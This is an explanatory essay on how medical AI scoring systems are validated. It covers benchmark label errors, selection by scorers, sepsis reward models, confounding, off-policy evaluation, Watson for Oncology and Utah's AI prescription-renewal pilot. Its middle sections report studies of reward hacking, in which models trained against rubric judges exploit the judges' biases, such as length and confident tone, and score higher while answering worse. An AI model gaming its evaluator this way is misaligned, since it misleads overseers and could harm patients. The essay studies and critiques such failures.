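Labels can be wrong even in tasks with clear rules. MedCalc-Bench tests whether language models can calculate 55 medical scores, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale, from a patient's notes. Its developers used GPT-4 to extract the facts from the notes, then used a program to calculate the reference answers. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues audited these answers in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025).

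Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the answers to all 1,047 test questions without seeing the original labels. The model could search the web and run code, and it attempted each question five times. It reached a stable answer on 887 questions. On 220 of these the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and on another 66 the result was that the score could not be calculated from the notes. At least 27.3% of the original labels were therefore probably wrong or impossible to calculate. In one case GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, and in another the program counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice.

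Three physicians then answered 50 questions themselves, one physician per question. Their answers matched 37 of the recalculated labels (74%) and 10 of the originals (20%). Ye and colleagues had chosen questions on which the two sets of labels differed most, so these percentages do not describe the whole benchmark. Assuming that every label the audit did not flag was right, they estimate that about 20% of the original labels and at most 9% of the new ones were wrong.

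To measure the effect of bad labels on training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B that differed only in their training labels. The copy trained on recalculated labels scored 71.4% on the test, and the copy trained on the original labels scored 62.6%. But the recalculated labels also served as the answer key, so the first copy would gain from learning any patterns in Gemini's labels, correct or not. The physicians' answers make it likely that much of the gain is real, and a test with only physicians' labels would show how much.

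Most of these errors could be corrected. Anyone who reads the notes can see which number is the albumin and check the arithmetic against a published formula. Some disagreements could be resolved just by making the question more precise. For example, a daily methadone dose above 60 mg is converted to an equivalent dose of morphine by multiplying it by 12 under older American guidance, but by 4.7 under current guidance. A 70 mg dose is therefore equivalent to either 840 mg or 329 mg of morphine, and either label can be right, depending on which guideline the question names.

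Rechecking the labels can't settle a dispute between schools of medicine. If one school considers a prescription suitable for liver heat and another doesn't, an auditor may find no error in either opinion. A developer could still learn from changing the labels, by training one scorer on each school's labels and comparing their scores on new prescriptions. The choice of school matters only where the scores differ, and in those cases a single match score would hide which school the developer chose. Randomly shuffling the labels, a control that researchers have used in work on sepsis, tests whether the labels matter at all.

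### Selecting and training for a high score

A scorer's errors matter more once software starts choosing whatever scores highest. Suppose the true quality of candidate prescriptions follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer adds an independent error with the same distribution. Software drafts 16 prescriptions and shows the doctor the one with the highest score. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, and the scores have a variance of 2, so

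expected top score = 1.77 × √2 ≈ 2.50

Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores. On average, they therefore contribute equally to a high score:

expected true quality = 2.50 / 2 = 1.25

The scorer overrates the chosen prescription by 1.25 on average, even though its average error across all 16 is zero. Choosing by score still helps, because a random choice would have an expected quality of 0. Choosing with a perfect scorer would give an expected quality of 1.77.

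With errors like these, drafting more candidates always improves the true quality, though more slowly than it raises the score. The result changes if the scorer is completely wrong about some prescriptions. Suppose 2% of candidates have a true quality of −2 but contain something that always puts them at the top of the ranking.

| Candidates | Top score, random errors only | True quality, random errors only | True quality if 2% fool the scorer |
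|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −1.50 |

With 100 candidates, the scorer gives at least one bad draft too high a score 87% of the time, and the doctor then sees a draft much worse than one picked at random. An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the fault, because it affects only one prescription in 50.

This rise and fall in true quality is called over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues (2022) plotted the curves that later work refers to, using a large reward model in place of human judgement. Training a language model against a scorer can have the same effect as drafting very many candidates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias and noise. A model can't learn anything from random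 noise, but it can learn what triggers the bias, such as length or a confident tone.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a language model on medical tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria. During training, its scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which GPT-4o-mini had newly given credit. By the end, that share had risen to 65%. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

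The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria. With this judge, the share of new credit that the panel rejected stayed between 15% and 21%, and HealthBench scores rose until the end of training. But when outside judges compared whole answers without a rubric, they still preferred the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to rubrics that reward completeness but don't cover faults such as irrelevance.

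*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a sharper reversal, in which rubric training raised a small model's coverage of the rubric's criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness score, based on physician-written criteria not used in training, from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. A judge model applied the physicians' criteria, so the size of the fall depends partly on that judge.

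The paper attributes the loss in appropriateness to adding up points, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy extras. Grouping the same criteria raised appropriateness to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss, while training on answers only about half as long recovered almost none. This is good evidence that adding up points contributes to the loss. But even ProRubric reached only 36.8, far below the untrained model, so most of the loss has another cause. Mahmoud and colleagues propose that the rubrics are missing criteria, which could explain some of it.

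These experiments used judge models with rubrics, so a trained prescription scorer might fail at an earlier or later point than those judges did. Developers can watch for this during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade new answers every 20 steps, and tracks the gap between their grades. A widening gap is a reason to stop training, but one that stays narrow is only limited reassurance because both judges may have the same bias.

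### Leaving disputed cases to people

A scorer can abstain when the evidence is weak and pass the case to a person. The usual measure of how much this limits the scorer is coverage, the share of cases it still decides.

Lin tested this with the depression raters after resetting their thresholds. The majority verdict was right for 78% of people. When Lin accepted a verdict only if at least 80% of the raters agreed, 71% of people still received a verdict, and it was right for 86% of them. A single rater was also right for 83% of these people, so much of the gain came from removing hard cases.

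People above the threshold for depression were more likely to be left for review. In a typical split of the data, the software kept 82 of the 104 people below the threshold but only 24 of the 45 above it. It detected depression in only 56% of the people it kept who were above the threshold, so agreement among raters gave little protection against missed depression.

Whether abstaining improves care depends on what the reviewers do. The figures imply that the majority verdict was right for about 58% of the people set aside:

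(0.78 − 0.71 × 0.86) / 0.29 ≈ 0.58

If reviewers were right about 80% of the cases they reviewed, overall accuracy would rise from 78% to about 84%. If they were right about only 58%, the clinic would have paid for the reviews with no gain in accuracy. Either way, it would need enough staff to review 29% of its patients.

A model can also abstain because it lacks the information to answer a question. Ye and colleagues count "unknown" as correct when the notes lack a fact that the calculation needs. A prescription scorer would similarly output a request for the missing pulse reading or pregnancy test before giving a score. This kind of abstention is easier to justify because the missing fact could settle the question.

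When physicians disagree on principle, a reviewer can't supply the right answer either. If a hospital sends such a case to a physician from one school of thought, it will get that school's verdict. The patient still gains a named person who can explain the choice and discuss the alternatives. But the hospital first has to find these cases, and disagreement among scorers may not reveal them if the scorers were all trained on one school's labels.

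## Evidence from patient outcomes and from use

Physicians from rival schools may disagree about a prescription but still agree that the patient should survive and go home. Researchers can therefore test a reward model by checking in hospital records whether patients whose treatment scored higher did better. The result is hard to interpret because doctors choose treatments partly according to how ill the patient is.

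### A score learned from discharge summaries

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) trained a scorer on the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust both as the patient's condition changes. The study used 25,370 stays at a Boston hospital, divided into four-hour steps over at most 72 hours. At each step, the patient's state is described by 48 variables, such as blood pressure and lactate, and the action is one of five fluid levels combined with one of five vasopressor levels.

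Nobody rated the individual doses. Instead, a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each patient's discharge summary and rated the whole course of treatment:

| Rating | Course |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed |
| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survived with a very poor outcome, such as new dependence on dialysis |
| 4 | Survived and partly recovered |
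| 5 | Survived and recovered well |

The language model also gave each summary a relevance between 0 and 1, according to how much it revealed about the treatment of sepsis.

Tan and colleagues then paired patients with different ratings and trained a small neural network to give the better-rated patient's treatment a higher total. The total R for a stay is the sum of the match scores at every step:

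R = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

If patient i has a higher rating y than patient j, the loss for the pair is

L = w log [1 + e^(m − (R_i − R_j))]

This would be the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss if w = 1 and m = 0. The margin m grows with the gap between the two ratings, so the scorer has to separate a 5 from a 1 by more than it separates a 5 from a 4. The weight w is the gap in ratings multiplied by both relevances. A pair rated 5 and 2, with relevances of 0.9 and 0.8, has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16, while a pair rated 5 and 4, with relevances of 0.5 each, has a weight of 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

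The scorer has to estimate from thousands of hospital stays which doses helped. If a patient recovers despite a bad decision, that decision gets some of the credit for the recovery.

Three clinicians rated 150 of the summaries by the same criteria. The language model's ratings agreed with theirs about as well as the clinicians' ratings agreed with one another, with an average kappa of 0.910 compared with 0.917. This version of kappa penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. The clinicians gave exactly the same rating in 74% of comparisons, and the model's rating was the same as a clinician's in 72%. High kappas are easier to reach here than for most of the judgements in earlier sections, because a discharge summary records whether the patient died, which alone separates ratings 1 and 2 from the rest.

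### Correlation with outcomes and the shuffled-label control

Tan and colleagues used rank correlation to compare each stay's total score with patient outcomes. Rank correlation is 1 if two measures put patients in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. The outcomes included organ-support-free days, which are days in the first week on which the patient was alive without vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis. They also included a discharge score, which runs from 0 for death or hospice to 7 for going home.

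| Reward | Death | Organ-support-free days | Time until shock resolved | Discharge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | −0.57 | 0.48 | −0.22 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | −0.08 | 0.41 |
| Learned from shuffled ratings | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For the last row, the researchers shuffled the ratings among patients and retrained the scorer. The correlations almost disappeared, so the training method alone doesn't produce them. The ratings must contain information about how patients fared.

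But much of that information is whether the patient lived. Every patient who died had a rating of 1 or 2, so the scorer learned to predict death, which partly explains its correlation with death. The same applies to the discharge score, because the summaries given to the language model included where the patient went after discharge. The correlation with organ-support-free days is more informative. It is 0.10 higher than for the survival-only reward, which suggests that the summaries add information about recovery beyond survival.

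Comparisons between the first two rows need some caution. The survival-only reward gives every survivor the same positive number and every patient who died the negative of that number, so its correlation with death should be −1. The paper reports −0.64 and doesn't explain the difference.

For a new patient, the scorer uses only the measurements and doses, not the discharge summary, and its scores still correlate with death at −0.57. Agreement with clinicians could not have shown this, because the clinicians rated summaries, not doses. However, the measurements could account for the whole correlation. A patient with failing organs and high lactate is more likely to die whatever the doctors do, and a scorer could learn to give such patients low totals without using the doses at all.

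Shuffling the ratings among all patients can't show whether a scorer's correlation with death reflects illness or treatment, because it removes the information about both. Researchers could learn more by shuffling ratings separately among survivors and among those who died, to see what information the summaries add beyond survival. They could also train a scorer without the doses. If it predicted death equally well, the correlation would be no evidence that the original scorer can tell good treatment from bad.

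Tan and colleagues show that the learned score falls as doses rise for patients with mild organ failure, while for those with severe organ failure it is higher for moderate doses than for minimal ones. This pattern is clinically plausible, but the scorer could have learned it from the way doctors choose doses, even if the doses made no difference.

### When sicker patients get the drug

Suppose a drug has no effect. Doctors give it to 80 severely ill and 20 mildly ill patients, and withhold it from 20 severely ill and 80 mildly ill patients. Half of the severely ill patients and 90% of the mildly ill patients recover, with or without the drug.

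| | Severely ill | Mildly ill | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the drug | 40 of 80 recover | 18 of 20 recover | 58 of 100 |
| Did not get it | 10 of 20 recover | 72 of 80 recover | 82 of 100 |

The drug appears to lower the recovery rate from 82% to 58%, although it does nothing. Epidemiologists call this confounding, because severity affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. A scorer trained on these outcomes without information about severity would mistakenly give low scores to this drug, and even to one that helped. If the drug raised recovery to 60% among the severely ill and 95% among the mildly ill, 67 of the 100 patients who got it would recover, which is still far below 82%.

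The bias can also make an ineffective drug look effective. If doctors stop giving the drug to patients they expect to die, the patients who still get it will survive more often than those who don't.

If the records include severity, researchers can compare patients who are equally ill. In the table, 50% of severely ill patients and 90% of mildly ill patients recover in both groups. But doctors also respond to things that nobody records, such as grey skin or a worried nurse. Adding more patients doesn't remove this kind of confounding, because their records leave out the same information.

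The second part of the sepsis study shows how difficult the adjustment is. Tan and colleagues used the learned score as a reward to train a policy, a rule that recommends a dose for every state, and measured how far clinicians' doses were from the policy's. They adjusted for age, other illnesses, organ failure, lactate, ventilation and shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure. For each standard deviation of extra distance, patients had 62% higher odds of dying, 0.84 fewer organ-support-free days and 7.8 more hours of shock.

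For less severely ill patients, the policy usually recommends little or no treatment, so the doctors who departed from it most were often giving high doses. They may have done so because their patients were sicker than the six adjustments account for, which means we can't conclude that doctors should have followed the policy.

Tan and colleagues repeated their analysis with a control policy that picks doses at random, and the results support this concern. Distance from the random policy had no association with death, but shock resolved 4.2 hours *sooner* for each standard deviation of distance (confidence interval 3.5 to 4.8 hours). Tan and colleagues call the associations in this control weak or inconsistent, though this one is more than half the size of the main result. The random policy uses no information about sepsis, so the association must come from the doses that doctors chose. With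 five dose levels, a random dose is on average 2 levels away from no drug and 1.2 levels away from a middle dose. Patients who got no drug therefore count as far from the random policy, and they tend to be the least ill.

Tan and colleagues repeated their work on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam and found similar patterns. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but confounding could still explain the patterns because doctors in Amsterdam also give more treatment to sicker patients. Tan and colleagues describe their results as associations and call for prospective testing.

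### Records of patients who improved

Some developers, including those of the TCM prescription scorer, instead keep only the records of patients who did well and treat their prescriptions as good examples. Even if doctors had assigned treatments at random, such records could not show that a prescription caused the improvement, because they leave out the patients who did not do well.

Suppose 90 of 100 patients recover after prescription X and 30 of 100 similar patients recover after prescription Y. A developer who keeps only the records of patients who recovered has 90 for X and 30 for Y. The recovery rates, which showed that X was better, can't be calculated from those records.

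The number of remaining records can't replace recovery rates, because it also depends on how often doctors use each prescription. If doctors give X to 900 patients, of whom 60% recover, and Y to 100 patients, of whom 80% recover, the developer keeps 540 records of X and 80 of Y. A scorer that learns from how often each prescription appears would score X higher, even though Y has the higher recovery rate.

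Many patients with colds, back pain or indigestion would have improved without treatment. Others see a doctor when their symptoms are at their worst, so they are likely to be better by their next visit whatever the doctor prescribed. Filtering for good outcomes usefully removes some disastrous prescriptions from the training data, but it keeps ineffective ones when the patient recovered anyway.

### Rewarding survival and estimating an untried policy

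Another approach uses the patient's outcome as the reward. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) assigns each stay +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies, with no reward earlier in the stay. This avoids having a language model judge the quality of treatment, and few people would dispute that survival matters. But a patient who goes home well and one who leaves on permanent dialysis receive the same reward.

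Their system first trains a language model to imitate doctors' doses. At each four-hour step, the model proposes eight candidates, and a separate network, the critic, makes two estimates of each one's long-term reward. The system favours candidates whose two estimates are close, and picks the one with the highest estimated reward. Selecting doses this way can lead to over-optimisation if the critic overrates some of them.

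No patient has been treated by this system, so Pei and colleagues used off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's results from records of other people's decisions. One way to do this is to give more weight to patients whose doctors did what the policy would have done. If doctors choose a certain dose with probability 0.2 and the policy chooses it with probability 0.4, a step with that dose counts double. The weights multiply over a stay, so a handful of patients can determine the result. After ten steps, a patient has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if the policy was twice as likely as the doctors to choose each dose, and 1/1,024 if it was half as likely.

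Pei and colleagues used a doubly robust estimator, which starts from a model's prediction of the reward and corrects it with the weighted records. On 500 test patients, the estimated value was 0.881 for the system and 0.667 for the doctors, a difference of 0.214 (confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300).

The paper's diagnostics make this result hard to trust. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would be as informative, was 1.9 out of 500. By the end of the patients' stays, one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight, even after the researchers had capped the ratio at each step at 20, which affected 47% of the steps. The same method also gave values outside the possible range of −1 to 1, with −1.498 for a random policy and 1.022 for an unfiltered version of the system.

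The size of the estimated gain is another reason for doubt. Rewards shrink by 1% per step, and the average patient had 9.6 steps, so even if every patient survived, the average value would be about 0.92. A value of 0.881 would mean that about 2% of patients died, compared with 15% in the records. Pei and colleagues say their values are not estimates of changes in mortality, but a gain that would correspond to saving most of the patients who died is probably an error.

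A second estimate of the gain, from the predictive model alone, is 0.118. The doubly robust estimate also uses this model, so neither estimate is independent confirmation of the other.

Pei and colleagues also tested the system on 571 patients in Beijing, where it chose only vasopressor doses. For this test, they blended each policy with the doctors' usual behaviour until the weights were less extreme. The estimated gain fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the data are compatible with no gain. The random policy, blended in the same way, had the same estimated value as the doctors' behaviour. Either blending had made the policies too similar to distinguish, or the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish the doctors' choices from random ones.

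Off-policy evaluation is still useful for rejecting bad policies and deciding which of the others deserve a trial. It becomes less reliable the further a policy departs from existing practice.

### A score built from readmissions and length of stay

Survival is a poor measure for many conditions, because treatment mainly affects how patients live. Lange, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and validating a machine learning pharmaceutical therapy recommender system*, had to define success for hospital patients with schizophrenia. They averaged four quantities, each scaled from 0 to 1 so that higher is better:

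b = ¼ (time between admissions + time between drug switches + shortness of stay + fewness of visits)

They then added 0.05 if the patient never switched drugs, subtracted 0.10 for one switch or 0.20 for two, and limited the result to between 0 and 1. A patient with b = 0.70 would score 0.75 with no switches and 0.50 with two.

Anyone can calculate this score without asking an expert to judge the prescription. But experts could easily dispute the formula, which leaves out side effects and how the patient feels. A short stay counts as a success even if the hospital discharged the patient too early, and a patient readmitted to a different hospital can look like one who stayed well. When Lange and colleagues tried other weights, their system performed about as well. This means the alternative scores were also predictable, but it doesn't show that they measure recovery well.

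The chosen version of the system finds the seven most similar past patients and uses their scores to predict how well each drug would do. It was developed on 1,152 patients, and its typical error on new patients from the same hospital was 0.116. The error was 0.498 on 32 patients from Chicago and 0.578 on 66 earlier patients from the original hospital. Predicting 0.5 for everyone cannot give a typical error above 0.5 on this scale, so the system did worse than a constant guess on the earlier patients. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that its predictions transferred badly.

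In 163 first visits, the prescribed treatment was not among the system's top three. Patients averaged a score of 0.57 on the treatments their clinicians chose, while the system predicted an average of 0.45 for its own first choice. Lange and colleagues conclude that clinicians achieved better outcomes in these cases. But no patient received the system's first choice, so this compares an observed score with a predicted one. If the system underestimates the scores of unusual patients whatever drug they take, the same gap would appear even if its choices were just as good. Comparing its predictions for the prescribed drug and its own first choice would remove that problem, but the predictions would still come from records in which doctors chose drugs to suit the patient. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the system is vulnerable to confounding and describe it as a proof of concept.

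### Watson for Oncology

Patient outcomes take a long time to appear and are hard to interpret, so developers often go back to measuring how often their systems agree with doctors. The best-known example is Watson for Oncology, which IBM built with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to recommend cancer treatments and sold to hospitals in several countries.

Researchers tested Watson for Oncology mainly by concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched either the treatment doctors had given or the recommendation of a tumour board, a group of specialists who plan a patient's treatment together. In 2018 Somashekhar and colleagues reported concordance of 93% for 638 breast cancers at a hospital in Bengaluru, India. They counted a match if the software either recommended the board's treatment or listed it for consideration. The board also reviewed the cases of disagreement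 again, to allow for treatments that had become available since its first decision.

Results elsewhere were very different. A South Korean hospital found concordance of about 49% for colon cancer. A Chinese study published in 2019 found 96% for ovarian cancer but only 12% for stomach cancer. Some of this variation reflects local practice. Doctors in East Asia often treat stomach cancer with S-1, a drug that is not approved in the United States, so software trained by New York oncologists would likely disagree with them. Concordance rates don't measure whether the software was right or whether patients lived longer.

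In 2018 the health news outlet STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson for Oncology, and that doctors had trained the software largely on hypothetical patients. IBM later discontinued the product, and in 2022 it agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to an investment firm. After years of concordance studies, hospitals still had no evidence that the software's advice was good, although its commercial failure doesn't prove otherwise.

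Researchers still grade models by whether they agree with doctors' recorded decisions. *PatientWM* (Kan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts how intensive-care patients will respond to candidate treatments and ranks the treatments by the predicted consequences. The researchers checked whether the model ranked the doctor's recorded treatment first, which it did 75% of the time when that treatment was among the candidates. Under this test, a model would score lower if it ranked a better treatment above the doctor's.

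### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah allowed an AI system to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the programme the first of its kind in the country to be approved by a state. Doctronic's system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. It covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company as long as it keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections.

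The system makes a decision instead of giving a match score, but the evidence for it raises the same questions. When the pilot began, Doctronic said that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The state later released five months of results, and TechTarget reported that the clinicians who reviewed the system's renewal recommendations agreed with it in most cases. These results come from the state rather than the company, but the state runs the programme. They can't confirm the 99% figure, because it concerns treatment plans and the pilot covers only renewals.

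High agreement is also easy to achieve if most requests are routine. If physicians would refuse 30 of every 1,000 renewals, a system that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time and catch none of the 30. Agreement may also be inflated if the reviewers saw the recommendation before deciding, since a busy physician may accept a suggestion that looks reasonable. Having some physicians decide without seeing the recommendation would measure this effect.

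The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that physicians review every recommendation in the first phase. This review protects patients, but it also means that safety results from that phase reflect the system and the physicians together and can't show how safe the system would be alone.

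The state plans to judge the pilot on more than agreement. The Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions* lists timely refills, whether patients keep taking their drugs, access, satisfaction, safety, efficiency and cost. These outcomes matter, but patients who request a renewal from an AI system may be more organised, healthier or more comfortable with technology than other patients. If they take their drugs more reliably, the pilot will look successful even if it changed nothing. Offering the service first to a random half of applicants would give the state a fair comparison.

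### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so severity and everything else that doctors notice should be similar in both groups on average. Researchers have run such trials of other medical AI tools, but not of the scorers and treatment systems described above. There appears to be no published trial of any learned scorer, or of any treatment system chosen for its high scores.

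Evidence on patient outcomes is also lacking for other medical AI tools. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi says there is too little evidence to claim that the AI systems doctors now consult will improve patients' outcomes. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, replies in effect that outcomes are the wrong test for some of these systems, because nobody expects a reference work to affect outcomes by itself. His argument is reasonable for software that looks up a dose, but weaker for a scorer that withholds prescriptions or chooses which one the doctor sees.

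A trial of such a scorer would have to separate its effect from that of the software that drafts the prescriptions. Researchers could have the same software draft several prescriptions for every patient and have a doctor remove any that are unsafe. The doctor would see the highest-scoring remaining draft for a randomly chosen half of the patients, and a random one of the remaining drafts for the other half. Any difference in recovery between the two groups beyond chance would then be due to the scorer's choice.

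Such a trial would also be possible in TCM. Patients and physicians would only need to agree on what counts as recovery and who assesses it, even if they disagreed about whether "liver heat" exists. Ideally, the assessor wouldn't know which group the patient was in. If higher-scoring prescriptions did not lead to better recovery, the match score might still reflect TCM teaching accurately, but a hospital would have no medical reason to filter prescriptions by it.

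The main obstacle to a trial is the number of patients it needs. Researchers would need about 1,470 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 60% to 65% at the usual level of statistical significance. An easier first step is silent deployment, which Tan and colleagues recommend for their own work. The software runs on current patients without showing doctors its advice. This can reveal missing data, implausible doses and scores that drift over time, but not whether patients would benefit, because nobody acts on the scores.
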